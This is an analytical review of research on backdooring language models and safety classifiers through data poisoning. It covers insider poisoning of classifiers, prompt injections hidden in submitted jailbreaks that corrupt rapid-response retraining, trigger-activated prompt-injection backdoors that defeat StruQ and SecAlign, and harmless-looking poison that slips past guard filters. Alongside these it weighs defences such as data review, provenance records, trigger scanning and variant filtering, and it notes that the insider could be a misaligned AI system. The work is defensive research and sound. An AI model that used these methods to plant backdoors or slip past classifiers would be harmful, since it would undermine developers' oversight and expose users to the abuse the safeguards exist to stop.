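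Researchers have not settled why clean data dilutes the poison so little. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution. But when Souly and colleagues trained models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of text, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training updates that include poisoned text. If so, the clean updates in between undo little of what the model learned from the poisoned text.

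Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the planted behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors that bypass safety guardrails. It also argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any into the training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

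Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to poisoning a classifier. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The pattern therefore also holds for a backdoor that bypasses a safeguard, not only for those that produce gibberish.

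The number of poisoned examples needed varies a good deal with the behaviour. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained an agent to send its user's credentials to an attacker whenever the trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and no run with fewer than 750 produced a working backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that backdoors in agents worked more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the largest size it tested. The success of at least one other attack did depend on the share of poisoned data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Phantom Transfer*, and it survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. A count measured for one kind of backdoor is therefore a poor guide to another, so the count for safety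 classifiers needs to be measured separately.

### Thirty-two examples

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff and members of its fellowship programme, considers an attack by an insider. The insider could be an employee who can edit the training data, or an AI system inside the company whose aims conflict with the developer's.

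They built classifiers on Qwen3 8B that read users' requests and flag those that would help someone cause biological harm. The training sets had about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, to which the team added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones. They ran each combination three times, choosing different examples to poison each time. They set each classifier's threshold so that it blocked 1% of about 5,000 harmless biology-related questions. Otherwise, a poisoned classifier might have seemed weaker or stronger simply because it was less or more strict.

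With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger got harmful requests past the classifier almost 100% of the time at every training-set size. Those examples made up about 0.4% of the smallest set, 0.2% of the middle one and 0.1% of the largest. If success depended on the share of poisoned examples, an attacker who needed 32 in the smallest set would have needed about 130 in the largest.

The largest of the three sets is only four times the size of the smallest, so this experiment alone cannot show that 32 examples would also be enough in a set of a million. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments make that more plausible because their sets varied in size by a factor of a hundred, but they tested a different behaviour.

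Bowers and colleagues then repeated the attack with data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the external classifier in Anthropic's second design. They tested it on 100 harmful inputs unlike those in its training data. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 67 of the inputs, and with 128, it worked on all 100.

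Each of these two figures comes from a single trained classifier, and results near the threshold can vary widely between runs. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random seed produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. Another run with 32 examples on Haiku might have given a figure much lower or higher than 67. Still, the result shows that about a hundred examples can be enough to backdoor a classifier close to the ones Anthropic uses.

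The backdoor bypasses only the classifier, so the attacker still needs a jailbreak for the protected model. But unlike UK AISI's team, an insider who already knows the trigger does not have to search for a way past the classifier. They can use the trigger for the first time when they need it, so batch-level monitoring would have no search to detect.

Poisoned data could also undermine the case for having several classifiers. If a developer trains an input classifier, an output classifier and an activation probe on the same examples, the same poison might put the backdoor in all of them. They could then all miss any attack that contains the trigger, even if their misses on ordinary attacks remained fairly independent. Bowers and colleagues attacked one classifier at a time, so this remains a guess.

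### Why red-teaming is a weak test

Developers judge these classifiers mainly by red-teaming. This makes sense for ordinary jailbreaks, because testers and real attackers both have to find a prompt that gets past the classifier. If hundreds of motivated people cannot find one, the next attacker will probably find it difficult too.

To find a backdoor, testers have to discover a trigger that the attacker already knows. If the trigger is a sequence of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities. Even if each of the 198,000 red-team queries to Anthropic's cascade with a probe had been a different guess, the chance of hitting the right sequence would have been about one in 700 million. Testers could do better if getting part of the trigger right lowered the classifier's score, but a classifier that responds only to the whole sequence gives them no such help.

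Planting a backdoor sometimes made the classifiers weaker against other attacks, which testers might notice even if they never found the trigger. Bowers and colleagues found that this loss could be small enough to go unnoticed before deployment, but they measured it with fixed sets of attacks. Human red-teamers revise an attack when it partly works, so a good team might detect a weakness that the fixed sets missed.

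Two other limits of the study affect how worried a developer should be. It tested only one kind of trigger, which resembles a prompt injection. A meaningless phrase might need more examples or do more damage to the classifier. The study also assumes that the attacker can already write to the training data. An insider with that access may have easier options, such as making the program that runs the classifier skip certain requests. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the insider might still prefer poisoning because a few wrong labels are less conspicuous than a code change and companies may have no standard procedure for reviewing data.

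### Keeping poisoned examples out

One recommended defence is to restrict who inside the company can access the classifier's training data. This is sensible and costs little, but some people will still need access, so requiring a second person to approve each change would help. Since language models write most of the data for a constitutional classifier, the restrictions would also have to cover those models and the programs that run them. Restricting employees' access would not stop outsiders, who may be able to poison a classifier through its update process, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes.

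A developer can also review the data. Bowers and colleagues expect small numbers of poisoned examples to escape a random check, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. If a reviewer reads $n$ examples from a set of $N$ that contains $k$ poisoned ones, the chance of reading at least one of those is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

If 32 of 33,000 training examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 9% chance of finding at least one. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to 63%, and reading 3,000 raises it to 95%. In a set of 8,000 with the same number of poisoned examples, reading 100 gives a 33% chance. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same, larger training sets are therefore harder to check by sampling. However, reading 3,000 short requests would take one person perhaps a week, which is little effort to protect a system meant to prevent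 help with biological weapons. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned example, which should often be possible because it is a harmful request with the wrong label.

Finding one poisoned example is not enough, however. A reviewer who reads 1,000 examples will on average come across about one of the 32, and deleting it leaves 31, which may well be enough for the backdoor to work. Provenance records help because they show where each example came from, who or what added it, and who has changed its label since. Once a reviewer finds one bad example, they can use its record to trace everything else from the same source. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the dataset and of the finished model. None of these studies measures how much provenance records would improve detection, and the records would be of little use if the insider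 could edit them too.

Checking every example by machine would be more thorough. A separate model could relabel the whole set and list the examples where it disagrees with the original labels. If it mislabelled 1% of the clean examples and labelled all the poisoned ones correctly, the list for the largest set would have about 360 entries, 32 of them poisoned, which a person could read in a day. But a trigger that resembles a prompt injection might also mislead the checking model. Bowers and colleagues mention exhaustive automated review as a possible countermeasure but leave it for future work, so it has no measured detection rate.

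The finding about counts suggests another defence, which these studies did not try. A developer could split 33,000 examples into four parts, train a classifier on each and let the four vote. Thirty-two poisoned examples spread at random would leave about eight in each part, well below the number that worked reliably. To win a majority, the insider would have to add something like a hundred, and a reviewer who read 1,000 examples would have a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one. The drawback is that the developer would have to run four classifiers instead of one, and each would be weaker. In Bowers and colleagues' experiments, the smallest training set produced less robust classifiers even without poison.

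### Searching a finished classifier

If poisoned examples still get into the training data, the developer can test the trained classifier for a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such tests, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of these act as safety classifiers and label a harmful prompt safe when it contains the trigger. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or have the training data.

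In the simple method that worked best, the tester adds each string from a long list of candidates to about 150 prompts, then ranks the strings by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches, including GCG, found strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger. This also suggests that automated red-teaming is unlikely to find a backdoor by accident, since a search that stops at the first string that works will usually stop at one that isn't the trigger.

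Results for the safety classifiers were mixed across the six base models. On classifiers built from three of them, the trigger caused 83% to 100% of harmful prompts to be labelled safe, and no candidate stood out like this on the matching clean classifiers. On one built from Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. A developer would be unlikely to deploy a classifier that almost any added word can defeat. On one built from OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd. On the sixth, built from Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoor itself worked at most 15% of the time.

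Hughes and colleagues put the true trigger on the list of candidates, along with about 24,000 random tokens, and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real tester has no guarantee that the list includes the trigger or that the position is right, so half of 28 does not estimate the chance of catching a real insider. If the trigger were a pair of tokens from the same list, there would be 576 million pairs to try, and real triggers can be much longer.

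The *ToxScreen* backdoors may also have been easier to find than the ones in Bowers and colleagues' classifiers. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the *ToxScreen* training data, mostly 10%, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% in Bowers and colleagues' data. The difference in the number of poisoned examples is smaller, because the *ToxScreen* training sets were small and 10% probably meant about a hundred examples. It is unclear whether the percentage or the number matters for detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues warn that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks may fail when the attacker plants the backdoor differently. Hughes and colleagues cite them for the point that results depend heavily on how intensive the poisoning is.

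Unlike the tester in *ToxScreen*, a developer who suspects an insider can search the training data. A fixed trigger has to appear in every poisoned example, so the developer could list phrases that recur in examples labelled harmless as candidates. The list would contain the trigger unless the insider had deleted the poisoned examples after training, so it is worth keeping a copy of the data that nobody can alter. This method would not work for a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a style of writing.

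Another kind of test tries to extract the trigger from the model. In February, Microsoft (2026) published a scanner for open models that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Language models memorise some of their training data, so the tester lets the model write freely and looks for fragments of poisoned examples. AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%.

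This is the best detection rate among these tests, but it may not carry over to guard models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free writing on a backdoor triggered by a theme instead of a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The models that Microsoft's team scanned had also learned to write text, whereas a classifier may learn only to label or score it. Such training is unlikely to make the classifier memorise the trigger in a form it could write out, so the scanner might miss a working backdoor.

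## Poisoning a classifier through its update process

An insider who poisons a classifier needs permission to edit its training data. Outsiders rarely have that permission, but some providers now train their classifiers on variations of outsiders' jailbreaks, which gives those outsiders some influence over the data.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method behind this practice. It was motivated by the poor record of fixed defences, some of which attackers broke in public within hours of release. A provider would watch for new jailbreaks and retrain its classifier as soon as it had seen a few examples, rather than try to build a classifier that withstands every future jailbreak.

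### Learning from one example

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak may learn its exact wording and miss the same trick applied to another subject. Peng and colleagues therefore give the example to a language model, which summarises the strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The provider fine-tunes the classifier on these variants, all labelled unsafe, together with ordinary requests labelled safe.

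The team tested this on six known jailbreak strategies, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the input classifier in front of three different protected models. They took one successful example of each strategy and had the language model attempt 1,000 variants of it. After retraining, the success rate of further attacks with the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. Real attackers change a method once it stops working, so the team also tested modified strategies that the classifier had not seen. The success rate of those attacks fell by a factor of more than 15.

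Most of the benefit came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the original examples, repeated to make up the same amount of data, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test may understate the increase because the harmless requests for both training and testing came from WildChat, a public collection of messages to ChatGPT.

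Anthropic has adopted the method. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists it among the company's responses to new jailbreaks and sets a target of days to weeks for strengthening the classifiers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues organised. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, but deploying it could take days. Many of the later prompts probably came from the same people refining the same ideas, so the test is better evidence about follow-up attacks than about new kinds of attack.

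Fast retraining helps most when an attacker needs a jailbreak to keep working, as someone making a weapon probably would. Anthropic expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fast retraining offers much less protection if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### From 18 submissions to 1% of the training data

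A model can make one example useful by writing many variants of it, but the variants may also repeat anything else the example contains. The model has to read an attacker's text to write them, so it is exposed to prompt injection, just as an agent is when it reads a stranger's email. Peng and colleagues warned in general terms that attackers who knew about the update method might find ways to exploit it.

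*Rapid Poison*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates such an attack. The attacker submits jailbreaks that also contain a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. If the injection works, that model writes the examples the attacker wants, and the update process labels them unsafe along with the rest. The submission must still pass as a real jailbreak, or the provider would have no reason to use it.

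The researchers simulated the process with 300 jailbreaks from each of three strategies. A language model turned each group of 300 into 1,000 variants, and 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat brought the training set to 6,000 examples. The attacker controlled 18 of the jailbreaks, all from one strategy. On average, they produced

$$18 \times \frac{1000}{300} = 60$$

training examples, which is 1% of the set. Each jailbreak served as the model for either three or four variants, so the exact number lay between 54 and 72. These figures assume that every injection succeeds. Some failed, so the true share of poisoned examples was lower.

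*Rapid Poison* also claims that a single submission can grow into hundreds of poisoned examples. That did not happen in this simulation, but it could under the conditions Peng and colleagues tested, where one example produced 1,000 variants. An attacker who supplied the provider's only example of a new strategy might control nearly all the training data about it. The simulation used only one size of training set, so it cannot show whether 60 poisoned examples would be enough in a much larger one. Other poisoning experiments suggest they would be, because the number needed stayed nearly constant as the training set grew.

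### Blocking harmless requests

The simpler of the two attacks makes the classifier block requests it should allow. The injection gets the variant-writing model to produce harmless requests that share some feature, such as a format or a subject. Because these enter the training set labelled unsafe, the classifier learns to treat that feature as a sign that a request is unsafe.

The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4, a newer Meta guard model with 12 billion parameters, on the poisoned data. They used exam questions from a standard benchmark to test formats and subjects. Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of these questions.

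| Target of the attack | Targeted harmless requests blocked | Other harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, JSON, HTML or YAML format | 100% | 0–23%, depending on the format |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | 0–2% |
| One of five subjects | 77.8% on average | 4.7% on average |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of those that mention Claude |
| Programming tasks | 100% | 0% of general requests |

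Individual subjects varied widely around the average, from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law. The attack on econometrics also affected other quantitative subjects. On a harder exam that the attacker had not used, the classifiers blocked 85% to 100% of questions in the targeted format, so they had learned the formats and not just the questions.

The attack's precision depends on what the poisoned examples resemble. In the attack on ChatGPT, they were ordinary WildChat requests with the name added, and the safe examples were the same kind of request without it. The name was the only consistent difference, so the classifier learned to react to it. When the poisoned requests came from elsewhere, the classifier wrongly blocked 48% of requests about Claude, up from 19%.

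The attack also depended on the injection. When the researchers included the name in the submitted jailbreaks without an injection, the classifier blocked only 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned the name.

*Rapid Poison* is less clear about attacks that make the classifier block ordinary requests in general. According to its introduction, 1% poisoning can block up to 88% of them, but its description of the detailed results gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. Either rate would make the classifier unusable, and the provider would notice before releasing it.

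A narrow attack is harder to spot. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns the targeted subject and the poisoned classifier blocks every such request. Refusals would rise by 0.1 percentage points, tripling the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade with a probe, so a provider that tracks refusals would probably notice. If the subject accounts for only one request in 100,000, the increase would be 0.001 points and would be lost in daily fluctuations, even though people who work on that subject would find the model useless for it.

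Retraining can also cause overblocking without any attack. In Anthropic's test, false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributes this to the classifier blocking more general biology, and thinks more harmless examples would fix it. A provider that expects such side effects might mistake a mild attack for one of them. It might also respond to the overblocking by raising the classifier's blocking threshold, which would let more harmful requests through.

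### A backdoor made by leaving something out

It is harder for this attacker to make the classifier let harmful requests through. An insider can label harmful examples as safe, but every example that comes from a submission is labelled unsafe. *Rapid Poison* gets around this by teaching the classifier which features unsafe requests lack.

Suppose the attacker chooses gardening as the concept. The training data contains some harmless requests about gardens, labelled safe. The attacker gets similar requests added to the training set with every mention of gardening removed and the label changed to unsafe. Gardening is now the clearest difference between two groups of very similar texts with opposite labels, so the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of safety. The attacker can later get a harmful request past the classifier by adding gardening to it.

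The researchers tested three real concepts at a poisoning rate of 1%, using 100 plainly harmful requests for each. When the concept was characters from a popular series of novels, the classifier missed 87% of the requests, compared with 6% before poisoning. When it was a common type of request about generative AI tools, the classifier missed 96%. A reworded trigger that never appeared in training produced a miss rate of 98%, although the abstract gives 96% as the maximum. The success of the rewording suggests that the classifier had learned something broader than a fixed string of words.

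The backdoor also worked on jailbreaks that the update was supposed to stop. When an LLM rewrote jailbreaks from one of the three training strategies as stories set in the world of the novels, the poisoned classifier missed 55% of them. It missed only 15% when the same jailbreaks had the characters' names scattered through them but no story. The unpoisoned classifier missed 5% of the jailbreaks with scattered names, so the names alone had little effect.

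As with an insider's backdoor, the attacker would still have to make the protected model answer and get that answer past any output classifier. The experiments did not test either step.

*Rapid Poison* said in the abstract of an earlier workshop version that both attacks flip nearly all the labels they target. The ICML version claims this only for some cases, which fits the results better.

### Why omission might work

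The researchers offer their explanation as a hypothesis. They support it with measurements inside the poisoned Llama Guard 4. At each layer $\ell$ of the model, they averaged the activations for unsafe prompts and for safe prompts, and took the direction from the safe average to the unsafe one:

$$\hat r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}}{\|\mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\|}.$$

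For a new prompt $x$ with activations $h_\ell(x)$, the product $h_\ell(x)^\top \hat r_\ell$ measures how far the prompt lies in the unsafe direction. From about layer 30 onwards, harmful requests scored high. Prepending random text of the same length as the trigger changed their scores little, but adding the trigger moved the scores sharply towards those of harmless prompts.

The trigger therefore changes how the model represents the request in its later layers, as well as its final label. This rules out the possibility that any added text would confuse the classifier, but it does not show that the classifier learned the association from the concept's absence, which is the distinctive part of the hypothesis.

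In the simplest version of the explanation, the classifier learns by comparing similar texts with and without the concept, which would require a fair number of safe examples that contain it. But at most three conversations in the safe data mentioned the novels, and the backdoor still worked on 87% of requests. The third concept, instructions to write in a natural, human style, appeared eight times, and its backdoor worked on 73% of requests with a short trigger. *Rapid Poison* suggests that the classifier also draws on pretraining, where it mostly saw these concepts in harmless text. This is possible, but pretraining text has no safety labels, so the classifier would have to connect that harmless text with the "safe" label by itself. A more direct test would be to repeat the attack with the same poisoned examples and different numbers of safe examples about the concept.

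Whatever its cause, the effect does not depend on how the classifier is updated. The backdoor still worked when the researchers put the poisoned examples straight into the training set, both for Llama Guard 4 and for Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier. An insider who could add examples but not change their labels could also use this attack.

A backdoor based on a broad concept is easier for red-teamers to trigger by accident. They have almost no chance of guessing ten random letters, but they often wrap harmful requests in fiction, and some might happen to choose the right novels. They might not realise they had found a backdoor, however, because a successful story would look like an ordinary jailbreak.

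### Getting poisoned text into a real update

The experiments ran on a simulated update process, and several parts of it were easier for the attacker than Anthropic's process probably is.

Submissions in the simulation had to pass an LLM judge's checks that they were harmful and had the same aim as the original request. The judge rated 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful and 88% as keeping the original aim, similar to the rates for ordinary jailbreaks (90% and 89%). A jailbreak submitted to Anthropic's bounty programme must also get past the deployed classifiers, which few people have managed. Participants have to apply to join, and Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by severity before responding, which gives someone a chance to notice an odd submission.

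An attacker could also plant a jailbreak without applying to the bounty, either in ordinary user traffic, which Anthropic searches for jailbreaks, or on a public forum that its contractors watch. The attacker would still need a jailbreak that works, and could not tell whether Anthropic had used it.

The choice of model to write the variants also matters. The simulation used Google's Gemini models, whose safety filters developers can adjust, because GPT and Claude models refused the task. Those refusals are weak evidence that a provider's own process is safe, since a provider can use an internal model without refusal training, as Sharma and colleagues did to generate data for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Such a model might be more or less susceptible to injections than Gemini, but *Rapid Poison* reports no results for one.

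*Rapid Poison* also compares OpenAI's update process for its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, to rapid response, but the resemblance is limited. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), most of the attacks come from an LLM it trained to find prompt injections, and the process retrains the agent rather than a guard model. OpenAI says it can also feed in techniques it observes in outside attacks and imitate them. If its staff or models recreate a technique without copying the attacker's text, an injection in that text would be less likely to reach the training data.

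### Screening submissions and variants

The researchers tested two defences. In the first, an LLM checked each submission for an injection before the variant-writing model read it. The checker missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate varied with the attack and reached 24% for the one aimed at programming tasks.

At the average miss rate, only about two of 18 poisoned submissions would get past the check, so the attacker would need to send around 175 to get 18 through. The provider would catch more than 150 of them, which should make the campaign obvious. The researchers also tried to remove the injections and keep the jailbreaks, but in 35% of the cases that the check caught, this deleted the whole submission, and in 56% it left parts of the injection behind.

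Discarding every suspicious submission would be simpler and would lose few clean ones. This becomes a problem when a submission contains a new jailbreak that works, because the provider needs an example of it to train on. Staff could write a clean example by hand, which is feasible for a few important jailbreaks.

For the second defence, the researchers replaced the variant-writing model with SecAlign-70B, the Meta model from the 2026 competition that was trained to resist injections. In the attack on professional law, false positives fell from 98% to 0%. The injections in this test were fixed, however, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat a SecAlign model almost every time. The researchers did not test automated attacks, but they expect them to find a working injection for any variant-writing model. The search would be difficult for an outsider because the variants are never published,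 so the attacker would have to develop the injection on a proxy and hope that it transferred.

The most obvious check missing from the simulation is a filter on the variants. The poisoned examples in both attacks are largely harmless requests, which should look out of place among variants of a jailbreak. If a filter discarded 90% of harmless texts and 10% of real jailbreak variants, six of the 60 poisoned examples would remain, along with about 2,650 of the 2,940 genuine ones. The provider could then generate more variants to replace those it lost.

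*Rapid Poison* mentions this kind of filter but does not report testing it. A filter strict enough to remove the poison might also remove unusual jailbreaks, which a classifier most needs to learn from. An attacker who expected the filter could try to make the poisoned examples look harmful. Results were weak when the target's name appeared in real jailbreaks without an injection, which suggests that harmful-looking examples would be much less effective for overblocking. Nobody has measured how they would affect the omission backdoor.

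The researchers conclude that a rapid response system cannot combine fast adaptation, good performance on harmless requests and resistance to poisoned data. Their experiments do not establish this in general, because they left out the filter that seems most likely to help. Adding that filter would barely delay an update, even if checking a few thousand variants took an extra hour, because retraining and evaluation already take Anthropic two or three hours and release may take days.

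## Backdoors in the protected model that prompt injections activate

An attacker who poisons a guard model still has to manipulate the protected model. Poisoning the protected model can do more damage, because an agent acts on that model's output. An ordinary prompt injection has to be persuasive enough for the model to follow it. With a backdoor, poisoned examples have already trained the model to follow any instruction that contains the trigger, so the injection no longer has to be persuasive.

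Let $u$ be the user's instruction, $d$ a document the model reads, $v$ an instruction hidden in the document and $s$ the trigger. The attacker wants a model that behaves like this:

$$m(u, d) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } v & \text{if } d \text{ contains } v \text{ marked with } s,\\ \text{response to } u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can choose $v$ long after training and change it for every victim, so one trigger serves for many tasks.

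### The attack and its results

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, built such models. They assume an attacker who can add a few examples to the data for instruction tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns to follow instructions, but cannot change the training program or the finished model. The attacker might publish a large, mostly clean dataset and wait for a developer to use it, or work as a paid annotator and submit poisoned examples. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the trigger and an instruction on a web page that the model may read.

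The team trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B on 100,000 examples, 2% of which it had poisoned. Each poisoned example contains two ordinary instructions, one marked with the trigger, and an answer that responds only to the marked one. None of this text is harmful. The team then trained the models to resist injections, as a careful developer would, using about 20,000 further examples and either StruQ or SecAlign, two published methods that teach a model to rank instructions by source.

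There are four test tasks. In the phishing task, the hidden instruction tells the model to output a phishing address instead of answering a question about a document. In the advertising task, it tells the model to write an advertisement for a company. The general task uses simple unrelated questions to check that the backdoor works for any instruction. In the extraction task, the model must reveal a password that its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it to keep secret. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models. "Ordinary" is the best of five standard injections without the trigger.

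| Task | StruQ, ordinary | StruQ, backdoor | SecAlign, ordinary | SecAlign, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7.0–39.4% | 96.4–100% | 0–0.4% | 97.8–98.2% |
| Advertising | 8.6–18.0% | 100% | 1.4–1.8% | 50–100% |
| General | 0.6–32.5% | 92.5–98.1% | 0–0.6% | 90.0–99.4% |
| Extraction | 18.3–32.2% | 73.6–88.9% | 9.6–55.8% | 59.1–63.5% |

Defences that only change the prompt did not stop the backdoor. On the first three tasks, it succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, whether the prompt repeated the user's request after the document or warned the model about injections. Such warnings could even make ordinary injections more successful. The plainest injection worked on Llama in 25.8% of phishing tests with no defence, and in 71.0% when the prompt told the model not to obey instructions in the document.

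The backdoor was weakest at extracting passwords, where the attacker's instruction contradicts an explicit prohibition. On Mistral with SecAlign, it raised the success rate by less than eight percentage points over an ordinary injection.

The low success rates for ordinary injections were measured with fixed texts, whereas Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat StruQ every time. As with a poisoned guard model, the backdoor's main advantage over adaptive attacks is that the attacker doesn't need to run a search that the defender might notice.

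The attack is also fairly easy to notice. With no defence, the model answered the user's own question in less than 1% of the general tests. Chen and colleagues count this as a strength, but a user who asks about a museum and receives only a web address will probably suspect something. The judges of the 2026 injection competition would have rejected many such attacks because they were not hidden well enough.

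### Why ranking instructions by source failed

The training examples for StruQ and SecAlign are documents with injected instructions. StruQ trains the model to give the answer $y_u$ to the user's instruction. SecAlign also shows it the wrong answer, $y_v$, which obeys the injection, and trains it to increase

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_v\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_v\mid x)},$$

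where $x$ is the whole input, $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave that answer before this training.

The developer does not know the trigger, so no $x$ contains it. A model that ignores every injection except those with the trigger can therefore do perfectly on these examples, so training does not correct this exception. The comparison with $\pi_0$, which already contains the backdoor, also discourages changes that the examples do not require.

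This explanation goes further than Chen and colleagues' own, but it fits the one clear exception in their results. SecAlign halved the advertising attack's success on Mistral, which they attribute partly to training examples that happened to resemble requests for advertisements. The defence seems to have worked best where its training examples resembled the attack.

A weakly learned backdoor is easier to remove. In the phishing task on Qwen, poisoning 0.5% of the data (500 examples) worked about as well as poisoning 2%. At 0.1% (100 examples), the success rate was around 70%, and StruQ reduced it to around 7%. These tests used only one dataset size, so they don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples made the difference, though the number has mattered more in most other studies of backdoors.

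### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Chen and colleagues also tried defences designed for backdoors. Fine-mixing replaces some of the poisoned model's parameters with those of the clean pretrained model, then trains the mixture on clean data. On Llama, it reduced the phishing attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. The same attack still worked 37% of the time on Mistral and 71% on Qwen, and advertising attacks worked between 50% and 92% of the time across the three models. The paper's conclusion that backdoor defences are ineffective is too strong given the phishing result on Llama, but a developer could not rely on a method whose results vary this much.

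Two other defences use perplexity to look for poisoned examples before training. The first discards the most unpredictable examples, but it would have kept the poisoned ones, which are more predictable than clean examples because they repeat some of their text. Their average perplexity for Llama was 1.93, compared with 2.96 for clean examples. The second looks for words whose removal makes a text much more predictable, but removing the trigger lowered the poisoned examples' average perplexity only from 1.93 to 1.90.

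These failures are weak evidence against other filters, such as a simple count of recurring words. Draganov and colleagues tested a word count on a conventional backdoor with an unusual trigger word, and it caught every poisoned example without a false alarm. An LLM reviewer also caught all of them, with 6% false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not test either method, so their poison may be easier to find than the perplexity results suggest. An attacker could use a common phrase as the trigger instead, but ordinary users might then set off the backdoor by accident.

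No model in the experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that run most commercial agents. The experiments also included no other defence layers, such as limits on an agent's permissions, which a backdoor does not lift.

### Poison that contains nothing harmful

Many developers would screen training data with a guard model instead of counting words. This works well against the usual way of planting a jailbreak backdoor, which pairs the trigger with harmful questions and harmful answers. *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoned data designed to get past such a guard. In this attack, the user supplies the trigger to get answers the model would normally refuse.

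Every question and answer in the poisoned examples is harmless, so the guard model has no harmful content to detect. The examples teach the protected model only to begin its answer cooperatively when the trigger is present. Refusal training depends heavily on how an answer begins, so a model that has started to cooperate with a harmful request will often continue.

The experiments used four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned. Before training, a guard model called DuoGuard, set to a very strict threshold, removed every example it classified as unsafe. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered when the trigger was present, as judged by GPT-4o. BadNets is a standard attack that uses openly harmful examples.

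| Poison in the training data | No filter | DuoGuard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful (BadNets) | 75% | 17% |
| Harmless-looking | 79% | 87% |

DuoGuard removed most of the openly harmful poison. It cannot have removed much of the harmless-looking kind, since the attack worked at least as well after filtering (87%, up from 79%, a rise small enough to be chance in a test of 120 requests). The harmless-looking poison also hid the backdoor better. Without the trigger, the model trained on it refused almost all harmful requests, whereas the unfiltered BadNets model answered 70% of them, which any routine safety test would reveal.

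Kong and colleagues then added examples of proper refusals to the training data, up to a tenth of the total. With these and DuoGuard in place, the attack still succeeded on 67.5% to 83% of requests across the four models. But one example in ten was poisoned, which is a high share, and the attack succeeded less often when fewer were poisoned. The trigger was also a fixed string found by gradient search, so a filter for odd or repeated text might catch it even though a filter for harmful content missed it. In a layered defence, an output classifier would still check the harmful answer before it reached the user.

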